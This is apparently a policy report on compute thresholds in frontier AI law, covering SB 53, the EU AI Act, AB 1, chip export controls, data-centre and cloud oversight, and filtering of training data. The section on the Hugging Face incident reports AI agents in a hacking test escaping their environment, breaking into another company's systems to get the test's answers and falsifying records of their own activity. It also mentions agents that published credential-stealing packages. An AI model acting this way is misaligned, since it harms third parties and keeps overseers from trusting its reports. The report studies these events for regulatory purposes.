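A law could also apply only to models that show dangerous abilities in tests. This approach targets the danger most directly, but somebody first has to decide which models to test. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that it would discourage developers from looking for dangerous abilities, because a company that never looks never triggers the rules. Researchers also disagree about how to measure some of the most worrying tendencies, such as deceiving developers during training. If a government doesn't publish the criteria it uses to judge models, developers don't know what their models have to meet. ARI (2026), a US advocacy group, wrote in August that the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases of frontier models on unspecified criteria.

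### Notification and the power to stop a run

Notification is a small burden on a developer whose model turns out to be harmless, so it can be justified if few developers have to notify anyone and they can estimate their compute in advance. Compute doesn't have to be a precise measure of danger, and the government doesn't need to be able to find every hidden cluster. According to Transformer, it is hard to imagine a company spending hundreds of millions on a model and then lying to the government about it, with a good chance of getting caught. A threshold that is too high or out of date is a greater risk than such a lie.

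A government can do a lot of damage if it wrongly stops a training run. Stopping a run on 100,000 H100s for a week would waste about $34 million at $2 per chip-hour, unless the developer had other work for the chips. Sastry and colleagues discuss licences for large-scale compute, which critics fear would shut out competitors and let established companies influence their own regulators.

A government power to stop a training run is hard to justify unless models can do serious harm before release. Otherwise the government could let the run finish and test the result. The power also depends on the government being able to find the chips and cut off access to them, since an order to stop matters most when a developer doesn't want to obey. And if competitors can soon reach the same capability cheaply, stopping one company may only delay a dangerous model by a few months. That delay could still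 be useful, but it is a much weaker reason for a costly order.

Even if all of this holds, the amount of compute can't show that a particular run is dangerous. By Heim and Koessler's reasoning, compute should determine which developers are supervised, but an order to stop should require better evidence, such as alarming test results or a security failure. Some proposals rely on compute much more heavily, such as the one in MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*. It describes a ban on runs above 10^24 FLOP, with advance approval, monitoring and a power to pause for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Such strict limits make sense only if nobody can yet tell safe runs from dangerous ones and allowing a dangerous run would be far worse than stopping many harmless ones. They would also be hard to enforce, because three or four H100s can perform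 10^22 FLOP in 90 days.

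## Compute thresholds in law

Legal compute thresholds determine which developers or models have extra duties, not whether a model is dangerous or safe. California's SB 53, for example, applies to companies based on the compute they use to train models. The larger of those companies must then publish how they assess whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk.

The EU's AI Act comes closest to treating compute itself as a sign of danger, because it presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. A developer can rebut this presumption with evidence about the model's capabilities, and the European Commission can classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk because of other features, such as its number of users. SB 53 has no such exceptions, so a badly chosen threshold does more harm there.

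### The rules compared

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 introduced the 10^26 FLOP threshold into American policy in October 2023. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but by then California lawmakers had used the same number in SB 1047, and they kept it in SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, credits SB 53 with inspiring similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), all three states' laws centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

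| Rule | Compute line (FLOP) and extra conditions | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25; the developer can rebut the presumption of systemic risk | Test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, secure the model, report serious incidents | In force |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | Tell the federal government about training, security and safety test results | Revoked in January 2025 |
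| California SB 53 | 10^26; more duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish a safety framework and reports on new models, report critical safety incidents | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 and $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | Enacted, takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Modelled on SB 53 | Transparency, safety frameworks, incident reports | Enacted |
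| Anthropic's proposal of June 2026 | 10^25, and either $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending | Sets which companies a frontier AI law should cover | Proposal |

The executive order's lower threshold for biology partly addresses Newsom's concern about small, specialised models. At $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10^23 FLOP costs only about $140,000, so the order could cover a model that a university group might train. SB 53 has no comparable second threshold.

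CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* points out that SB 53 and the RAISE Act put duties only on model developers, whereas SB 1047 would have put some on compute providers and auditors too.

Anthropic's proposal combines a lower compute line with a test of company size. A run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million at the same price, which many start-ups can afford, but few of them have $500 million in AI revenue or spend $1 billion on research. Sacks's objection that a 10^25 line would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley is therefore weak against this version. Coverage would depend mostly on the revenue and spending conditions, and the compute line would mainly exclude large companies that don't train large models.

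### What SB 53 requires, and for which models

SB 53 has two levels. At the first, any company that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP is a "frontier developer". When it releases such a model, it must publish basic facts about it, such as its intended uses and any restrictions on them. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and it may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

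Under California law, a frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework, summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model, and regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use of its models. Only large developers face civil penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation, less than Anthropic spends on compute in 15 minutes.

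A laboratory that has nothing to sell yet stays on the lower level, and a16z's proposal has the same gap. In its findings, the legislature mentions wanting to avoid burdening smaller companies that are behind the frontier.

SB 53 also leaves a gap for the smaller models of large companies. A single training run above 10^26 FLOP makes a company a frontier developer, but most of the law's duties apply only to its models above that threshold. Anthropic is probably a frontier developer, since outside estimates for its largest models range from 3 × 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP, but it says it trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10^26 FLOP. If so, SB 53 doesn't require release reports for those models and only encourages the company to report incidents involving them.

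The law's whistleblower protection is wider than its duty to report incidents, because it covers risks from a frontier developer's general-purpose models of any size. A safety employee can therefore warn the attorney general of a catastrophic danger from a model even if the company has no duty to report that model's incidents.

The legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that new legislation may then be necessary. The findings don't cover the case that has now arisen, in which models below the compute threshold are at the frontier.

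### How many models each line catches

A compute threshold is useful only if the regulator can handle the number of models it covers. Two forecasts from spring 2025 suggest that any fixed threshold will cover many more models each year.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) first estimates the size of the largest training run in each future year from the money invested in the cluster, the computing speed per dollar and the length of the run. It then assumes that other models will be distributed below the largest one much as they were between 2010 and 2024, with an adjustment for how many developers stay close to the frontier. Finally, it draws as many models from this distribution as it expects developers to publish that year and counts those above the threshold.

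The first model that the institute put above 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok 3, from February 2025. Its three scenarios for the following years differ mainly in how much companies invest and how many of them keep up:

| Scenario | Models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 | By 2030 | Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | about 10 | 61 | $30 billion |
| Median | about 30 | 235 | $200 billion |
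| Aggressive | about 80 | 528 | $1 trillion |

These figures cover only "notable" models, such as those that are highly cited, widely used or the best at some task. They exclude models that developers never reveal. They also treat a base model and its later versions as one model, so DeepSeek-V3 and R1 count once. A regulator could face a much longer list, especially under a low threshold. When Epoch AI made the forecast, it knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 FLOP, and only 156 of them were notable.

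In April 2025, Kumar and Manning forecast how many models would exceed certain compute thresholds. They estimated how much compute the whole industry would use for training each year and divided it among models of different sizes, in proportions based on past years. Their 90% interval for the end of 2028 is 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP and 45 to 148 above 10^26 FLOP.

Neither forecast can be judged yet, and the evidence since then is mixed. Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP by June 2025, so developers would have to add about 20 a year to reach even the low end of Kumar and Manning's range. Investment has grown quickly. By mid-2026, the Amazon site in New Carlisle had capital costs of about $35 billion, more than the conservative scenario allows for the largest cluster in 2030. The site's figure may include buildings as well as hardware, though.

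The largest training runs seem to have grown more slowly than spending. In the median scenario, they grow 4.6-fold a year, which would take the largest run from an estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 4 in July 2025 to about 4 × 10^27 by December 2026. The highest estimates for actual models are around 10^27, and they are guesses. Anthropic's disclosure also suggests that outsiders have been overestimating the training compute of at least one leading developer. These are reasons to expect fewer than 30 models above 10^26 FLOP at the start of 2027, but nobody has a reliable count because the leading companies no longer publish their totals.

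Training runs of 10^25 FLOP keep getting cheaper, and Anthropic's disclosure gives no evidence that fewer companies can afford them. A regulator that lowers its threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP should expect to cover many models, which is a good reason to combine the lower threshold with a condition on company size.

### Fixed lines and relative lines

A lawmaker could avoid a growing list of covered models by setting the threshold relative to the largest training run so far. A law might cover every model trained with at least a tenth of that run's compute. If Grok 4's training run were still the largest, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and it would rise whenever someone trained a model with more compute.

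The number of models above such a threshold should stay fairly steady. Kumar and Manning's median forecast was 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. Epoch AI found a historical median of three a year and projected 11 for 2030 in its median scenario. Over the projection period, the total above a fixed threshold of 10^26 FLOP would grow from about 30 to 235.

The drawback of a threshold set relative to the largest training run is that it rises while the compute needed for any given capability falls. Suppose a model is at the threshold today and algorithms improve threefold a year. A year later, another developer can match that model with a third of the compute, so the new model is at 1/3 of a fixed threshold. If the largest run also grows fivefold a year, the new model is at 1/15 of a relative threshold. After two years, the fractions are 1/9 and 1/225.

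Whether a relative or a fixed threshold is better therefore depends on the danger. If the worry is about abilities that no model has yet, and these appear first in the largest models, a relative threshold keeps the regulator focused on the right models. But a model that can help build a biological weapon is still dangerous once the largest models are ten times larger. A fixed threshold is better for dangers like that, though it has to be lowered over time to keep covering the same capability.

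A relative line is also hard to comply with. A developer would have to know the size of the largest run in the world, which is usually a competitor's secret. The line could also move during the developer's run if another company carried out a larger one.

These problems count against a relative line under SB 53's rules for revising its definitions. The state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, with the first review due by 1 January 2027, and consider whether a developer can tell before training whether the law will apply, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. A fixed number of operations does well on the first two criteria. It does less well on the third because outsiders have trouble estimating totals such as Anthropic's, but a relative line would require such estimates for two companies instead of one.

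A third option is to set a number in law and let an agency change it. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* would have let the state's Government Operations Agency set the compute threshold from 2027. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission amend its threshold without a new law. Changing the threshold in SB 53 is slower because the legislature has to pass any change. A state department can recommend changes, and an analysis by the California State Assembly expected its guidance to keep the law responsive to technological advances.

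The deadline for public comments on the first review also fell too early for commenters to address the Hugging Face incident or Anthropic's disclosure. The California Department of Technology said it would consider only comments that arrived before 1 June 2026, which was before the incident became public and half a year before the disclosure. The department can still take both into account as recent developments.

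### The Hugging Face incident

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. AI agents (models working on a task without supervision) left the test environment and broke into some of Hugging Face's systems to find the test's answers. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 700 agents took part in the attack. An internal model that OpenAI did not intend to release was mostly responsible, but agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company released on 9 July, were also involved.

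OpenAI apparently had no duty to report the hack to California under SB 53, even though the law was written to address dangers that include hacking and loss of control. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told lawmakers that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report.

A developer has to report an incident only if it involves a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and fits the law's definition of a critical safety incident. It is unclear which of these conditions Snow meant by "threshold."

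The definition covers four kinds of incident:

| Critical safety incident under SB 53 | Did the hack qualify? |
|---|---|
| Someone steals, changes or gains access to a frontier model's weights without authorisation, resulting in death or injury | No; nobody is known to have died or been hurt |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning over 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage from one incident | No; no harm on this scale is known |
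| Loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or injury | No, for the same reason as the first |
| A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

The fourth kind is relevant because some of the agents falsified records of their own activity. The law exempts deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI's test was designed to bring out hacking, not deception of OpenAI, so the exemption doesn't clearly apply. If it doesn't, the deception falls under the fourth kind only if it showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, published together with the institute's recommendations for California, argues that a developer can't make that judgement with confidence. A company that wants to avoid reporting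 can easily conclude that the risk did not increase enough.

Nobody outside OpenAI can determine whether the other condition, the compute threshold, was met. LawAI found no public data showing whether the internal model was above or below 10^26 FLOP. The reporting duty applies if any frontier model was involved, so the threshold would have ruled out a report only if both the internal model and GPT-5.6 Sol were below it.

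The state's other statements point to the law's definition of a critical safety incident. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law doesn't aim to cover every cybersecurity incident an AI company might have. That explanation concerns the kind of incident, and it would be odd if the models had simply been too small. In his executive order of 18 September, Newsom also asked for a new definition that would cover events like this one, and the report that followed in November recommended wider incident reporting, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

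Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the hearing it was "no secret" that no frontier company had met the law's thresholds when it passed. If she meant the compute threshold, her claim conflicts with Epoch AI's estimates that Grok 3 and Grok 4 had already been trained with well over 10^26 FLOP. She may instead have meant that no company had yet had an incident serious enough to report.

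The definition, as the state reads it, is enough to explain why California received no mandatory report. The compute threshold may have been a second obstacle, but lowering it to 10^25 FLOP without changing the definition would probably not have made the incident reportable.

Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, believes that SB 1047 would have covered it. But that bill's compute threshold would still have been 10^26 FLOP in 2026, so his claim also depends on compute totals that OpenAI has not published.

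OpenAI reported the hack to the European Commission's AI Office, although the EU's rules were not much clearer. The AI Act defines a "serious incident" in terms of death or serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. LawAI notes that "property" here seems to mean physical objects, which would exclude the hack. The Commission's non-binding guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model, and LawAI argues that these include attacks carried out by the model.

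It is also unclear how far the Act covers models that a company uses only internally. The Commission had a firmer basis in this case because OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 Sol to the public. An incident that involved only unreleased models might go unreported. In an earlier incident, in May 2026, OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not tell the AI Office about it.

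LawAI recommends that California define reportable incidents by events that anyone can observe, such as an autonomous cyberattack or a model getting around its developer's controls, whether or not harm results. It also recommends attaching the reporting duty to the developer instead of the model. A company that had trained one model above the compute threshold would then have to report incidents involving any of its general-purpose models, including small ones and those still in training. No one would need to establish how much compute was used to train the model involved in an incident, and companies that have never trained a large model would still be exempt.

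Besides imposing the reporting duty, California can sue developers. LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the hack, which he blamed on a lack of safeguards. But a lawsuit depends on the state finding out what happened, and in this case the public learned the details from OpenAI and from investigators whose access OpenAI had limited.

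### What AB 1 would change

On 7 December 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the ASSURE Act, which would revise both the compute threshold and the definition. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *RTFB*, a commentary on the bill's text, that the bill lowers the threshold to 10^25 FLOP. According to Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), it would also add loss-of-control events like those of summer 2026 to the list of critical safety incidents. Developers would have 24 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days, and one hour if lives were at imminent risk.

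AB 1 would define a large developer by spending instead of revenue, with a threshold of $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. A laboratory could then no longer stay on the lower level just because it had no sales. The threshold is a tenth of the research spending in Anthropic's proposal. MiniMax and Z.ai each spent more than $100 million on R&D compute alone in the periods Denain and Wu studied, so companies of their size could count as large if they trained a model above the compute threshold. Smaller companies above 10^25 FLOP would still have some duties under AB 1, whereas Anthropic's conditions would exempt them entirely, so Sacks's objection about start-ups applies much better to AB 1.

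AB 1 would also require more of large developers than SB 53 does. They would have to accept evaluators assigned by the state, and all frontier developers would have to assess catastrophic risks before using a model internally. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) adds that the Office of Emergency Services could order a developer to suspend a model's training, use or release. These heavier duties make it more important that the threshold covers the right companies. A developer wrongly classed as large under AB 1 would have state evaluators inside the company, whereas under SB 53 the developer of a harmless model above the threshold has to do some paperwork.

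The bill has powerful backers, including the attorney general, but it is at the start of the legislative process. A draft federal law could override parts of it.

AB 1's threshold of 10^25 FLOP would cover many models that fall below SB 53's, probably including many of Anthropic's. But if algorithms keep becoming three times as efficient each year, by early 2029 models as capable as those now starting to fall below SB 53's threshold would fall below AB 1's too.

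## Checks before a run begins

Most of the duties in California's SB 53 concern models that already exist. But before a developer can start a large run, it has to obtain chips, house and power them, and assemble a dataset, often months or years ahead. The people who supply or approve these things could learn about a run early, and some could prevent it.

### Chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, controls exports of advanced chips and can block a sale abroad by refusing a licence. Chipmakers' and distributors' sales records show who bought which chips and how many. An overseer can use these records to work out the largest run a buyer could do, but not what the buyer plans to train. Export controls don't apply to sales inside the United States, so they provide no check on the runs that big American developers do at home.

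BIS rates chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. Nvidia's H100 has a TPP of about 15,800. BIS used to presume it would refuse licences to export advanced chips to China. Under a rule from January 2026, it considers chips below 21,000 TPP case by case if they also meet a limit on memory speed, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. Nvidia's H200 qualifies, but its newer Blackwell chips don't. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that the exporter must confirm no banned user will get access to the chips, even remotely or after the sale.

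That promise is hard to check because sales records don't show where chips go once the first buyer resells them. In March 2026 the US Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of AI servers to China, according to ProPakistani's *US to Location Track AI Chips to Prevent China Exports* (2026). Amazon's New Carlisle site cost about $50,000 per H100-equivalent. At that price, $2.5 billion would buy about 50,000 H100-equivalents, which could perform 10^26 FLOP in about two months if they were in a single cluster. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes a larger alleged case, in which the Chinese company Huawei used front companies to get more than 2 million chips from TSMC.

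Restricted chips are still reaching China. Stan (2026) reported in *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* that thousands of restricted B300 chips had gone on sale in Shenzhen in November. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing on 3 December that people are smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips into China, according to Faisal (2026) in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*.

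A location check could reveal that chips have left the place they were sold to. In the strictest version, a trusted server sends the chip a signal and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 2 milliseconds can be at most 200 kilometres away. A delayed reply can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but never closer. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore. The check works only if nobody has copied the secret key the chip uses to sign its replies.

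Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that such location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not Singapore from the Malaysian city just across the strait.

The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would make the Commerce Department require a safeguard of this kind for advanced chips sent abroad. The department could choose location signals, inspections or statements from the companies, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). On 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to attach the act to the annual defence bill, along with a bill that would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China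 for at least 18 months. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the act has a good chance of becoming law.

The chip industry's trade association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Congressman Bill Foster, who co-sponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could do it. Nvidia's actions support his account. On 30 November it announced that newer companies outside the United States that buy AI chips and rent them out, known as "neoclouds", must use its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the software uses signal delays and server data to check whether chips are where they should be, and that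 it covers more than 100,000 GPUs. That is a small part of the world's stock, and Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts.

Other objections concern the bill's details. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the March 2026 version mentions "periodic" inspections, which give a smuggler time to prepare, whereas nuclear inspectors can arrive at very short notice. The department would also have a year to impose the requirement. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that attackers could exploit the tracking features. That risk depends on the design, and inspections would avoid it.

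Even a perfect location check wouldn't stop a run. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, stresses that the bill doesn't require a kill switch or any other mechanism that could impair a chip. The government would learn that chips had moved, but not what they were computing. It would then have to pursue the people who moved the chips or refuse them more.

### Data centres

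A large data centre takes from just over a year to about 3.6 years to build, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026), and anyone who can buy satellite images can follow the construction. Epoch AI finds sites through news reports and images, studies permits and company statements, and then uses models to estimate each site's power, computing capacity and cost, according to its *Methodology*. Cooling equipment is one of the best clues. AI chips give off so much heat that this equipment usually sits on the roof or around the edges of the building, where it is visible in satellite images, according to TechSpot.

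Satellite images showed finished battery facilities and connected gas turbines for Colossus 2, a data centre in Tennessee. Epoch AI combined the images with statements by the owner, Elon Musk, and concluded that about 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips were running. At ordinary utilisation, that many chips could perform 10^26 FLOP in under two weeks. The turbines stood across the state border in Mississippi, possibly because approval was faster there, so someone who looked only at Tennessee's permits would have missed them.

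Power companies and local authorities know more than a satellite can show, because the builder has to apply to them. They can also stop a project by refusing a permit or a grid connection. But they normally consider issues such as noise, water and grid capacity, and have neither the expertise nor a mandate to judge the models someone might train there.

Outside observers see only some of the data centers. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* notes that states differ in how much they publish about construction. It also quotes Epoch AI's estimate that the sites on its map held about 15% of the AI compute chipmakers had delivered by November 2025. Epoch AI looks for the largest sites first, so its map probably covers a larger share of the sites that could host a frontier run, at least in the United States. Training spread over many smaller sites would be harder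 to detect.

The bigger problem is that seeing a site doesn't show how it is used. According to Epoch AI's *Data Centers*, a site may be used for experiments, training or deployment, and its buildings may or may not be networked together. Electricity use gives a further hint, because large training runs draw a lot of power steadily. But Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a review of 20 possible control mechanisms, that power use alone isn't enough to distinguish training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. Ansari found no published study of how often monitoring power use would raise a false alarm. An overseer can therefore use images and permits to list places where a large run could happen, a year or more in advance, but has to ask the owner or the tenant whether one is planned.

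### Cloud providers

Developers that rent their chips have to tell the cloud provider how many they want and for how long. The provider can refuse them, and its billing records already cover the type of chip, the chip-hours, the network and the power draw. Ansari rates these records as usable for oversight today. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million H100-hours, so a provider would be unlikely to overlook a customer planning one. But a company that trains on its own chips has no provider to check it, and Google and Meta own huge numbers of chips.

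In January 2024 the Commerce Department, concerned about malicious hacking, proposed requiring American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report when those customers train large AI models (Arnold & Porter, *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification*, 2024). The rule would not cover American customers. According to Wilson Sonsini's *First Proposed Rules Under Biden AI Order Issued*, it would also let the department block certain foreign customers or set conditions for them. The department has not finalised the rule, and AGORA, a database of AI laws, still lists it as a proposal under *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*.

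A different rule has since given the US government more control over cloud computing abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decided in 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore train on chips in Malaysia that it was not allowed to buy. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, closes much of this gap. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre outside the United States that they know will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China or another country under a US arms embargo. A data centre also needs a licence if it takes on such customers later.

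Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million TPP, counted across all data centres that are linked to work as one. This equals about 760 H100s, which could perform about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilisation, less than DeepSeek used to train V3. The threshold is therefore low enough to cover customers planning runs well below the EU's 10^25 FLOP. Because it is based on how much computing power a customer can use, it also covers customers who never train anything, though commercial recommender systems are exempt.

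The rule requires data centres and chip exporters to investigate who owns or controls their customers. Exporters now also need a licence to send chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS sees a high risk that the chips will be passed on, though buyers with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter files reports. Data centres that were already above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, according to *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026), which is based on reporting by The Information. Nvidia now also asks neoclouds for customer lists before it allocates chips to them. BIS is taking comments on the rule until 19 January, so the details may change.

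This is the strictest check on cloud customers so far, but it applies only to certain nationalities. An American or European developer could rent a hundred times as much computing power for a reckless run without needing a licence. Ansari describes a broader proposal by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, in which providers would add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at set fractions of a legal compute threshold, without needing to look at the customer's code or data. But a customer can use more than one provider, so the totals would be of little use unless providers shared them.

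### Choosing the training data

Developers can also make a model less dangerous by removing harmful material from the data before training, which no outsider can do for them. The EU's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, but neither it nor SB 53 requires them to filter out dangerous knowledge.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested how well filtering training data keeps knowledge related to biological weapons out of a model. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each, some on ordinary data and some on filtered data. The full filter first picked out documents containing suspicious terms, and a small language model then judged whether to remove each one. Most documents never reached the second stage, so filtering used less than 1% as much compute as training.

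The filtered models had much less knowledge of biological threats but did about as well as the others on unrelated tests. The team then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on up to 300 million tokens of text about the subject. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after pre-training. This resistance is especially useful for open-weight models, because anyone can fine-tune them and the developer can't recall them after release.

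These results come from small models, each of which took about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP to train by the usual formula, over 4,000 times less than a run of 10^26. A larger model may be able to work out more of the missing knowledge from the ordinary biology that remains. The attack was also modest, since a single H100 could process 300 million tokens for a model of this size in about nine hours. Someone with more money and more text could mount a much larger one.

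Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, has tried filtering on a model near the frontier. It removed material on cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it later published. The Next Web reported in October 2026, in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The filtered model fails about twice as often, but it still scores far higher than its predecessor, which got 33%, because the new model's other improvements raised the score much more than filtering lowered it.

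Knowledge of hacking is probably harder to filter out of training data than knowledge of biological weapons, because hacking draws on general programming skill. A document on how to make a pathogen more dangerous is fairly easy to recognise, and most users will never need it. But developers want models to be good at fixing bugs, and a model that understands software well enough to do this can often work out how to exploit the bugs it finds. Reinforcement learning on programming tasks can strengthen these skills further, even if none of the training text mentions an attack.

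Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information it gets later, such as from a web search. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use such information when it was in the prompt. Filters also remove knowledge that vaccine researchers or security staff may need. And removing knowledge does little to change how a model behaves. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face might have failed if they had known less about hacking, but they might still have tried.

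Filtering the training data takes little compute compared with the run itself, and is best done before training starts. A developer that discovers a dangerous ability afterwards can repeat the pre-training on better data or try to suppress the ability, but *Deep Ignorance* found suppression much easier to undo than filtering.

### Notice of a planned run

A regulator can ask about data or security before a run only if it knows that the run is coming. The EU's AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks after its model passes 10^25 FLOP, or after it becomes known that it will. The Commission's guidelines tell developers to estimate the total compute before starting the large pre-training run. A developer that settles its plans a month ahead must therefore give notice at least two weeks before the run begins.

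If the developer instead finalizes its plans on the day training starts, it can notify the Commission as late as two weeks into the run. By then, a cluster of 100,000 modern chips would have performed about 10^26 FLOP, having passed 10^25 on its second day. The developer would have complied fully, but the Commission would have missed its chance to raise concerns before the model had most of its abilities.

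While it was in force, Executive Order 14110 went further by requiring companies developing or intending to develop models above its thresholds to keep the US government informed about planned training as well as training under way. Owners of very large clusters also had to report the clusters' locations and computing power. Ansari gives the threshold for clusters as 10^20 operations per second and network links of 100 gigabits per second. The computing figure corresponds to about 100,000 H100s doing 16-bit arithmetic, or about 50,000 doing 8-bit arithmetic.

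In September 2024 BIS proposed to turn these duties into quarterly reports that would include plans for the next six months. That would have given the government plenty of warning of most large runs, but BIS had not finalised the rule when President Trump revoked the order. Ansari sees the order as proof that such reporting is workable, though nobody tested how accurate the reports would be if a company had a reason to mislead the government. SB 53 doesn't require notice of a planned run.

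Neither the EU's notification nor the executive order's reports gave a regulator the power to approve or forbid a run. Early notice does give the regulator time to ask about things that are easy to change before the start and hard to change afterwards, such as what the developer has filtered out of the data, who will have access to the weights, and when it will test the model. Developers already estimate their compute when they book the chips, so requiring them to send that estimate to a regulator a month before the start would add little work. If a developer later decides to extend a run past a threshold, it should have to give notice before the extension begins.

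## Checks during a run and before the model is used

A developer can follow its training run almost minute by minute, but outsiders see hardly any of this unless the developer shows them. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) suggests that companies tell the public or trusted partners in advance about a frontier run's dates, expected compute, data and expected level of capability, and how they will watch for risks during the run. An overseer could later compare this forecast with what the developer finds during training.

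### What the developer can observe

Compute is the easiest thing to track. Each step processes a known number of tokens, so the step count gives a running total of the compute used. One step of Llama 3.1 405B with 16 million tokens took about 3.9 × 10^19 FLOP. At that batch size and six seconds a step, the run would have passed 10^25 FLOP after about 257,000 steps, or 18 days. An auditor with access to the logs could compare this total with the chip-hours on the developer's bill.

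The loss curve shows whether training is going well. A developer that has forecast the loss from small runs can also notice early if a model is turning out better than planned. But the curve doesn't show which abilities the model has gained, so someone has to test a checkpoint. Because a checkpoint is a saved copy of the model, the run can continue during the test.

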